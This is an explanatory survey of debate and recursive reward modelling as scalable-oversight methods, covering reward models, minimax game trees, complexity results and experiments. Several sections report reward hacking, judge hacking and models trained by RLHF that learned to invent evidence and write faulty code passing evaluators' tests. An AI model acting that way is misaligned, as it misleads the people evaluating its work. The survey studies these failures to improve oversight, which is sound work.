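# Debate and recursive reward modelling: when adversarial checking gives correct verdicts

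## The problem of rewarding answers that people cannot check

Debate and recursive reward modelling are two 2018 proposals for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. In debate, two models argue against each other before a weaker judge, and the judge's verdict is the reward. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a model's work with help from models they trained earlier on simpler tasks. Researchers class both as scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker supervisor reliably evaluate or train a more capable AI system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used the term for a narrower problem, in which the designer can evaluate the true objective but doing so for every training example takes too many resources. Debate and recursive reward modelling also address the harder case in which a person could not evaluate the result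 at all without help.

### Training from human judgements

Both proposals extend reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a language model to do what people want. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes three processes that run at the same time. The policy, the model in training, produces outputs, and people choose the better output in each pair they are shown. Supervised learning uses those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce outputs with a higher predicted reward, and people compare some of the new outputs.

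The reward model gives every output a single number. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard way to connect these numbers with human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same main title, points out that comparisons can therefore show how answers rank against each other but not any absolute level of quality.

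*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this arrangement as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns on its own. This saves labour, because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people could supply. It also lets the policy find solutions no person would have thought of. In a common variant, a language model replaces the human judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) presents having each generation of models judge the training of the next as a natural course for AI development.

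### Errors that the evaluator misses

Language models with search tools now write long research reports on request. Such a report may contain hundreds of claims, and verifying a single one can take hours, according to Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026). *DeepFact*, their paper, tested how well specialists check these claims. Each specialist had published in the report's field, had picked the reports they felt surest about, and knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. For these tests, the researchers mixed in claims they already knew to be sound or faulty. Most were genuine sentences into which they had inserted an error, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained an error, so even if the specialists misjudged every sound claim, they must also have misjudged about a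 quarter of the faulty ones.

Suppose that judgements of this quality are used as the training signal, and an evaluator compares two reports. One leaves a question open because the evidence is thin. The other answers it and cites a paper that does not support the answer. An evaluator who never opens the cited paper prefers the second report, the reward model learns that preference, and reinforcement learning makes such citations more common. Random mistakes by the evaluator would mostly add noise, but training reinforces this one because it favours the same kind of output every time.

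This result is called reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is determined, without doing what the designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. They also note that the amount of bleach the robot uses may be a good measure of its cleaning until the reward is based on it, when the robot can pour bleach down the drain instead. Leike and colleagues call such cases reward gaming and distinguish them from reward tampering, in which the model interferes with the process that computes the reward. When the reward is a judge's approval, the corresponding failure is judge hacking, in which the model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right.

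Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this problem with human evaluators and ordinary training methods. They separately measured whether an answer was correct, whether an evaluator with limited time approved it, and the automatic score it received in training. After training, people approved the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one set of reading-comprehension questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and, in programming tasks, to write faulty code that passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators had only three minutes for a question about a long passage, and the models were small, so the figures are a poor guide to what a patient reviewer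 would miss. The results still show that training can teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it.

Automatic checks also miss problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review code changes that AI agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. All of the changes had passed a benchmark's tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgements, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes. Some objections were about style, and others were about bugs or a failure to fix the original problem.

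An evaluator can also err by rejecting good work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This is true when rejections are scattered, but if a judge regularly rejects correct answers that are hard to defend, the model has an incentive to give answers that are easier to defend and less accurate.

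### Help for the evaluator

Both proposals aim to use AI to make answers easier to evaluate than to produce. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what the supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In harder cases, a person would miss the flaw in an answer until somebody pointed it out, and the objection may have a flaw of its own that also needs pointing out.

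Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a large network exactly once can take an enormous search, while checking a proposed trip takes one pass along it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this in their research programme, but note that a bare yes or no may be as hard to check as to produce. They expect checking to be easier again when the user also demands an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to come up with.

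The specialists who struggled with research reports did much better with help. In a later phase of the same work, AI agents disputed existing verdicts and supplied evidence, and the specialists only had to decide which side had the better case. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds. The agents grew more capable from round to round, so the specialists' change of role does not account for the whole gain. The agents were also not trained to win the specialists' approval, so the result does not test the kind of training under which a helper might learn to mislead.

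In debate, two copies of a model, or two different models, take opposing sides, and each is rewarded for persuading the judge. Training therefore rewards them for criticising each other's answers. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a model that misreports a paper it cites must expect an equally capable opponent to open the paper and quote the passage that contradicts it. The judge can then read that passage without having to verify hundreds of claims. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether the claim is true in any given setting.

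In recursive reward modelling, people first train models to help with evaluation by doing narrow jobs that people can judge directly, such as comparing a citation with its source or recomputing a statistic. They then use these models to evaluate a whole research report and train the model that wrote it. That model may later help evaluate something harder. As the tasks grow, people contribute less to the evaluation, and the reliability of each new model comes to depend on the reliability of the earlier ones.

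### Completeness and soundness

Such a procedure works if it has two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. It is complete if an honest debater defending a correct answer wins, and sound if a debater defending a wrong answer loses to a suitable opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines both properties using probabilities. A debate has completeness c if, for a true statement, the honest side wins with probability at least c whatever the opponent does. It has soundness s if, for a false statement, the dishonest side persuades the judge with probability at most s, whatever that side does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it.

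In a criminal court, completeness would mean that true and well-presented charges end in conviction, and soundness would mean that false charges fail against a competent defence. A court could achieve soundness alone by acquitting every defendant, or completeness alone by convicting every defendant.

More often, improving one property partly weakens the other. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser repeatedly picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and compares it with fixed records, rejecting the schedule at the first failure and accepting it after enough passes. If the schedule violates one of its 100 requirements, a careful organiser has a 1/100 chance of finding the conflict on each check, so the bad schedule survives 300 checks with probability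 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the organiser misreads one harmless comparison in a hundred as a conflict, a faultless schedule also survives 300 checks only about 5% of the time. More checking therefore improves soundness but reduces completeness. If the organiser misreads only one comparison in 10,000, the faultless schedule passes 97% of the time.

Theorems about debate often establish completeness and soundness under different conditions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for instance, needs a special assumption about how an argument divides into smaller claims, but only to prove completeness. If the assumption fails, the guarantee against wrong answers still holds, but an honest debater with a correct answer may be unable to win. Soundness also comes in two strengths. What *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls statistical soundness holds against a dishonest party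 with unlimited computing power, while under computational soundness that party's chance of success depends on how long it can compute.

### Tests with known answers

To test whether a judge reaches the right verdict, researchers use questions with established answers, such as mathematics problems or programs with test suites, and withhold the answers from the judge. They also need a judge that cannot answer reliably without help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the judges include the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, their advisers are much stronger models, and every judge working alone scores below its advisers.

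Experimenters can put the judge at a disadvantage by using more capable debaters or by creating information asymmetry, where the debaters see a text or image that the judge cannot. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used both. For some questions, only the debaters could read the source article, and the judge received quotations that a tool had verified as genuine. For others, everyone had the same material, but the debaters reasoned better. Hiding the article is an easy way to create a judge who needs help, but debate may then succeed by supplying the missing passages, which would not show that the judge can follow an argument beyond its own ability. A gap in ability is closer to the intended use, in which a person judges a superhuman system. The analogy is still imperfect, because the judge and the debaters are usually models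 with similar designs and training data, and a person might fail in other ways.

Whether debate has helped depends on the comparison.

| Condition | What the judge has to go on | What a comparison with debate can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question, without assistance | Whether the stronger models help at all |
| Direct answer with the text | The question and the article otherwise hidden from the judge | How much of the missing information debate makes up for |
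| Consultancy | One model arguing for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time | Whether an opponent protects the judge from one-sided advocacy |
| Open consultancy | One model arguing for the answer it chose itself | Whether an opponent helps when the model argues as it normally would |
| Double consultancy | Two models' answers, given independently | Whether the exchange adds anything to a second opinion |

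Assigned consultancy is the most common baseline, and it is easy to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) observes that beating it amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy removes that handicap, but its results depend on how often present-day models happen to choose the right answer.

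The same authors object to the judge's accuracy as a measure of success, with an imaginary method they call OpenTrust. The model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be right more than 90% of the time too, with no oversight whatever. Their alternative is to ask what the model would earn in each of two cases:

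score difference = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in favour of truth. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero: lying pays exactly as well as honesty. For a debate in which two identical models speak simultaneously, this measure and the judge's accuracy coincide. For consultancy they come apart.

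Judge accuracy also differs from policy accuracy, which is how often the trained model's own answers are correct. A judge may be right about 95% of a model's present outputs, but training may then make the model produce more of the kinds of answers the judge gets wrong. A mediocre judge can still push a model towards correct answers over many examples if its errors follow no pattern. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the two measures separately in their 2026 training experiments. When they compared debate with training on a judge's verdict alone, they used the known answers only for measurement. They included the known answers in the reward only in separate runs, for instance to estimate how accurate the model could become with a reliable answer checker in place of the judge. Most earlier experiments only prompted existing models to debate and took judge accuracy as a stand-in for the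 value of debate in training, although the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged.

Trusting either method therefore depends on several assumptions. In debate, the payoffs must be opposed, so that one side gains whatever the other loses and neither benefits from leaving an error unchallenged. In both methods, the terminal evaluation, the judgement made at the end of a line of argument, must be accurate enough to build on. Refutation must be feasible, meaning that whoever looks for the flaw in a wrong answer can find it with the time and computing power available. The depth, which is the number of successive moves or splits between the original question and the terminal evaluation, must stay within bounds, or small errors and computing demands may accumulate. Training must also produce models that play as the theory describes, because a proof that honesty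 is the best strategy does not guarantee that a trained model has learned that strategy.

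## Debate as minimax search over a tree of arguments

### The rules of the 2018 game

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie concerns a specific game, whose rules Irving and colleagues set out in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
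5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to pick the debater who made the most useful true statement. Each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, as a contestant in a debating tournament might. The debate is mainly for training. A trained model can answer a question and stop at the second step, without a debate.

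Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose it. The first debater then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt certain after any of these statements and been wrong, so the judge's confidence is a poor guide to when the debate should end. Irving and colleagues instead end it when one side resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

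Some of this would be unnatural in human conversation. A debater that drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii instead should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater also loses if its opponent exposes a flaw in any one of its arguments, however many others it made. This keeps debates short, since nobody has to examine every argument. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may resist this rule, because a judge moved by one vivid point may keep believing it after the opponent shows that another point was misleading. The rule is also awkward for a case built from many pieces of weak evidence. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater was overconfident about it.

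### Working backwards through a tree

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can go. Each position is a node, each move is a branch leading to a new position, and a leaf is a position where the game is over. In a debate, each position is the transcript so far, and the judge scores each leaf.

The tree below represents a debate about whether a cited trial shows that a drug lowers blood pressure. The trial does not show this, because pressure fell just as much on placebo. To keep the tree small, only the proposer gives an answer. The critic then raises one of two objections, and the proposer makes one of two rebuttals. The proposer's score is the probability, in per cent, that the judge then gives to the proposer's answer, and the critic's score is 100 minus that.

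| Proposer's answer | Critic's objection | Proposer's possible rebuttals (judge's score) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The trial had few patients | It had enough to detect the effect (80); similar trials had fewer (60) | 80 |
| Yes | The results table shows the same fall on placebo | The table covers a secondary measure (20); pressure fell sooner on the drug (30) | 30 |
| No | Pressure fell by 8 points on the drug | It also fell by 8 points on placebo (90); 8 points is too little to matter (40) | 90 |
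| No | The abstract calls the drug promising | The abstract gives no comparison with placebo (70); abstracts often exaggerate (50) | 70 |

To find the best play, start from the end. The proposer moves last and picks the rebuttal with the higher score, which gives the last column. One turn earlier, the critic picks the objection that leaves the proposer with less. Against "yes", the critic cites the results table and holds the proposer to 30. Against "no", the critic's best objection is the abstract, which still leaves the proposer with 70. The proposer therefore opens with "no". The result is the minimax value of the game, the score when each side plays its best move at every turn:

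value = max (over answers) min (over objections) max (over rebuttals) of the judge's score = 70.

The judge sees none of this calculation. Under optimal play, the transcript contains the answer "no", the objection about the abstract and the rebuttal about the missing comparison, but none of the other seven leaves. The share of the tree that the judge reads shrinks quickly as the tree grows. With ten options at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates, and the judge still reads only one, six statements long. Irving and colleagues treat the entire tree as the reason for the answer, and a single path as evidence about the tree because strong opponents chose it.

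That evidence is less reliable when the opponents are weaker. If the critic never checks the results table, the answer "yes" earns 80, more than the 70 for the honest answer, and training teaches the proposer to say "yes".

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A strategy is a complete plan, including replies to moves the opponent ends up not making. In one equilibrium of the small tree, the proposer plans to answer "no" and give the best available rebuttal, and the critic plans to raise the most damaging objection to whichever answer the proposer gives. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a game in which both sides see every argument as it is made. They use the standard result that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a given player the same expected payoff.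 Debaters who know how each exchange of arguments would end can therefore treat the choice of opening answers as a simple game of its own.

Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of debate both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can come close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures. The definition of equilibrium guarantees none of this, because it refers only to the judge's scores, and an honest debater wins only if the judge scores honest arguments higher than dishonest ones.

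### More turns, harder questions

Suppose the judge gives only two scores, 1 if the proposer wins and 0 if the critic does. The maximum over the proposer's moves is then 1 exactly when some move wins, and the minimum over the critic's moves is 1 exactly when the proposer wins against all of them. The minimax value is therefore the truth value of a formula in which "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀) alternate. In the drug example, if a score above 50 counts as a win, there exists an answer such that for every objection there exists a winning rebuttal.

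*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the same game on a circuit of AND and OR gates. The debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns pointing to whichever input of the current gate supports their side. They end at a single bit of the circuit's input, which the judge looks up.

The formula connects debate with complexity classes, which group yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

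| Statements before the verdict | Question the judge helps to settle | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

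P contains the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer by itself. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a witness, meaning supporting information that such an algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one.

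Σ₂P contains the questions for which "yes" means that some first statement survives every possible reply. One example is whether the largest group of mutual friends has 300 members. The proposer presents 300 mutual friends, the critic tries to present 301, and the judge checks both. The polynomial hierarchy combines the classes for every fixed number of turns. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists generally expect extra turns to let the judge answer more questions, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved this even for the first turn, which would mean proving that P and NP differ.

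Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps solves the problem. This theorem is often abbreviated to DEBATE = PSPACE. Their proof is two lines long because a textbook result already turns every PSPACE question into a formula like the one in the last row of the table.

The idea behind the textbook result is a kind of debate. If recording a computation's full state takes m bits, the computation has at most 2ᵐ possible states. A computation that halts never repeats a state, so it finishes within 2ᵐ steps. The proposer claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes down its state at the halfway point. The critic says which half contains an error, the proposer writes down the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After m rounds only one step remains, and the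 judge checks it. A computation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

Conversely, an algorithm with polynomial memory can find the value of any such debate by exploring the tree one path at a time, storing only the current path and the best result so far at each turn. Debates of polynomial length therefore settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. Recursion to polynomial depth also reaches this class.

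The idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier is older than the debate proposal. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace it to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981. A 1992 result, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier that asks random questions can check any PSPACE computation with a single untrusted prover. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that this result requires a task with a precise mathematical definition, so it fails when the computation may consult a black box, such as a human judgement that nobody can write out as a program. Efficient verification is still possible in that case with two competing provers.

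### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting primes. The primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the correct count is 6. Suppose the proposer claims 7. It must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 7, so at least one of them is false. The critic challenges a false count, and the proposer has to split that range in the same way.

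| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Proposer's split | True split | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and the proposer loses. The judge has done four additions and tested one number. Wherever the proposer hides the extra prime, a false total always leaves a false count in one of the halves, and the critic can follow it down to a single number. If the proposer gives the true total and splits it truthfully, every count the critic could challenge is true, so the critic cannot win.

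Doubling the range adds only one round, so for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds and the judge's work stays easy. But the debaters must do an enormous amount of computation, because the critic needs to know where the false count is. A critic that challenged 1–8 in the first round above would be disputing a true count and would lose. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

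There might be a much faster method. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that two algebraic complexity classes, VP and VNP, differ. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), another of Fortnow's posts on Computational Complexity, explains that the result does not separate the traditional classes. We still don't know whether polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in #P, the class of counting problems that includes this one.

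Halving also works for a long simulation if each step has a single correct result. When the simulated process is random, a dishonest proposer can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. Irving and colleagues left this case open, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* later gave protocols for some random processes.

### From the rules of Go to a fallible judge

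AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, showed that this kind of training can work. Irving and colleagues describe it as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. A novice cannot tell whether a single AlphaZero move is good. But a second copy of the program can answer with a countermove, the first can reply, and when the game ends the novice only has to count the score. Human approval of each move would have been a worse reward than the final score, since some moves by AlphaGo, an earlier program, looked strange or wrong to experts, as Kovařík and Carey note.

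The score of a finished game of Go is exact because the rules define winning. Kovařík and Carey observe that in a debate about which immigration policy is better, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer. The terminal evaluation in such a debate is only the judge's estimate, and minimax search optimises that estimate. If the judge scores a misleading rebuttal too highly, a stronger search makes the proposer more likely to find it. AlphaZero had no such scoring errors to exploit, so its success is evidence that self-play can find strong moves, but not that strong moves in a debate will be honest.

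Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the human tendency to assess an argument by prior beliefs instead of its logic. A debate follows a single path, so the critic's case may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, training judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well.

Unlike a game of Go, which ends under its own rules, a debate may also reach its limit on statements too early. If the judge's opinion still swings with each new statement, the verdict depends on who spoke last. Researchers can detect this by asking the judge for an opinion after every statement.

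When a question is too deep to settle within the debate's move limit, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Suppose the question is who would win a long game, and the limit is 100 moves. One debater can claim that 100 moves will not settle it and then try to prolong the game. If its opponent wins within the limit, the claim was wrong; otherwise, the debater has justified its ignorance.

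### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak for serious debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, the ones the pen stroke touches. They then froze the judge, because training it together with the debaters would have required the correct labels during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody has them.

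Both debaters saw the whole image. One defended the true digit and the other a false one. After naming their digits, they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge had six, or four in a second version. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge then chose the digit it rated more likely of the two.

The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, without any learning. This search estimates the value of a move by trying many continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. The debaters ran 10,000 of these trials, called rollouts, for each move, and the frozen judge evaluated the end of each rollout.

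| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, lie fixed in advance | Honest debater's win rate, lie left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In the best-known results, the liar committed to a false digit at the start. The liar could still choose its best lie, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the nine lies succeeded. But the honest debater knew which digit it had to refute. If the image showed a 4 and the liar claimed a 9, the honest debater only needed pixels that made a 4 look more likely than a 9.

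In the version without commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, even if different pixels led to different wrong guesses, so the honest debater had to rule out all nine false digits at once. With four pixels, its win rate was 25.5 percentage points lower than with commitment. The prime-counting debate relies on commitment too. If the proposer could revise its counts after each challenge, it could keep moving the extra prime to the half the critic had not chosen.

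Kovařík and Carey generalise the digit game to "feature debate", where debaters can only reveal individual facts and the judge updates correctly on each one. They prove that if a question depends on at most N facts and each debater has N turns, optimal play leads to the true answer, because either debater can reveal every relevant fact alone. With fewer turns, the guarantee can fail. Counting the primes up to 16 depends on whether each of the 16 numbers is prime, yet a debate can settle the count in four rounds if the proposer also states totals, because the critic can point out any later claim that contradicts them.

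The order of play made a small difference. With six pixels and a fixed lie, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Kovařík and Carey prove that moving second is never a disadvantage in feature debate. Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides speak at once, or holding two debates and reversing the order in the second.

Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. It was easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8, for example. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which stopped an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Even evidence that nobody can fake may therefore mislead a judge if the rules exclude the evidence that would correct the false impression. Since the search had full access to the judge and no training took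 place, the experiment tested whether near-optimal play favours honesty with this judge, not whether models would learn to play that way.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that the honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls this assumption too strong. Real models have limits, so one may build a false argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent cannot find in time.

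The theorem also assumes optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to an equilibrium would still try to be honest and only miss some arguments, but they concede that this is "far from a solid argument".

The theorem assumes that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that never makes a mistake, and it allows a different judge for each problem. For counting primes, a suitable judge adds numbers and tests one for primality. Nobody can write such an algorithm for judging an immigration policy, so developers have to use the people and models available. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it to indicate that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit on debate. Experiments are needed to determine whether human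 judges are above that threshold.

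## Recursive reward modelling: trained helpers for the evaluator

Recursive reward modelling tries to make the evaluator more capable by adding trained helpers, one layer at a time. Debate instead leaves the judge's ability unchanged and relies on an opponent to present the decisive point in a form the judge can assess.

Leike and colleagues describe training a series of models in which each model, Aₖ₋₁, helps people evaluate the next, Aₖ. People train a reward model on their own unaided judgements and use it to train the first model, A₁. A₁ then helps them evaluate the outputs of A₂, and they use these assisted judgements to train A₂'s reward model. In general, Aₖ₋₁ might summarise a long document, supply background information, solve a subproblem or interpret the internals of Aₖ. Training all the models together may work better in practice, because each helper then trains on the outputs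 it will encounter. The models may even be copies of a single network.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what users want accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people manage to learn each other's intentions, and that machine learning systems can already learn concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture look like a cat. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The recursion depends on this second assumption because, if judging a novel took as much skill as writing it, the helper would have to be as capable as the model it helps to train. Leike and colleagues therefore require each helper to have a simpler task, in a narrower domain, than the model it helps to train.

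Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. People would take far too long to read every draft, so a helper summarises the plot, traces the characters' development and assesses the prose. The table adds one more level below this, where a person can check everything directly.

| Model | Task | What a person reads to evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| A₃ | Write a novel | A₂'s notes on the plot, characters and prose |
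| A₂ | Write such notes on a whole novel | A₁'s chapter summaries |
| A₁ | Summarise one chapter | The chapter |

The evaluation forms a tree. The verdict on the novel is the root, the verdicts on plot, characters and prose are the branches, and the judgements about single chapters are the leaves. Suppose a character dies in chapter 3 and attends a dinner in chapter 20. If A₁ reports both events, A₂ can point out the contradiction, and the person marks the novel down. If A₁ leaves out the death because it takes up only one line, neither A₂ nor the person will notice the contradiction.

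The split also has to cover every aspect of the evaluation. If no helper checks whether the novel copies passages from other books, A₃ may learn to copy them. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects the first left out.

### Amplification and debate

Recursive reward modelling is a variant of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In amplification, a person H answers a question by splitting it into subquestions, giving each to a copy of the model X, and combining the answers. X then learns to predict the answers that H produces with this help, and the improved X helps H in the next round. At first X answers at random, so it can only learn the questions that H can answer alone. It next learns questions that H can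 split into those, and so on. H needs to split each question only once per round, because X answers the subquestions directly instead of splitting them further.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses "imitative amplification" for the version in which the model copies the team's answers. In recursive reward modelling, the team evaluates answers instead of writing them, so Aₖ is not limited to answers the team could have written.

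Irving and colleagues connect debate and amplification through two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, as the questions that adversarial games of polynomial length can settle and as those that recursion to polynomial depth can settle. To count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, recursion would split every range in half and count the primes in both halves, producing a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. A debate follows only one path through that tree. Amplification trains a model to give the answer at each node directly, which works only if the model can learn those answers.

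Leike and colleagues similarly compare recursive reward modelling with one helper to a formula of the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where A₂ proposes a behaviour x, the helper A₁ responds with assistance y, and the user evaluates the result. But the formula requires x to hold up against every y, so A₁ has to give the y that counts most against x. If A₁ makes some other true and useful remark, it has not shown that x survives every objection.

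A cooperative helper has no particular incentive to find that y, because its reward depends on how useful the person thinks its help was. If a research report contains a clumsy sentence and a fabricated result, the helper might correctly point out only the clumsy sentence, and a person who does not know about the fabrication would have no reason to mark the helper down. In a debate, a critic that used its turn on the clumsy sentence would lose to a proposer who replied that style does not affect the conclusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on lies that sound consistent. Recursive reward modelling can also be adversarial, since Leike and colleagues allow for the models to be opposing players in a game.

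Debate also works better when there are many possible subquestions. Suppose a person can compare any two holiday destinations and wants the best of 1,024. In a debate, the first debater names a destination and the second wins by naming any better one, so two statements are enough. Amplification can use a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds of comparisons. The difference matters more when only one of a thousand possible subquestions would expose a flaw, because amplification relies on a questioner that imitates the subquestions people ask, and people may never think of that one.

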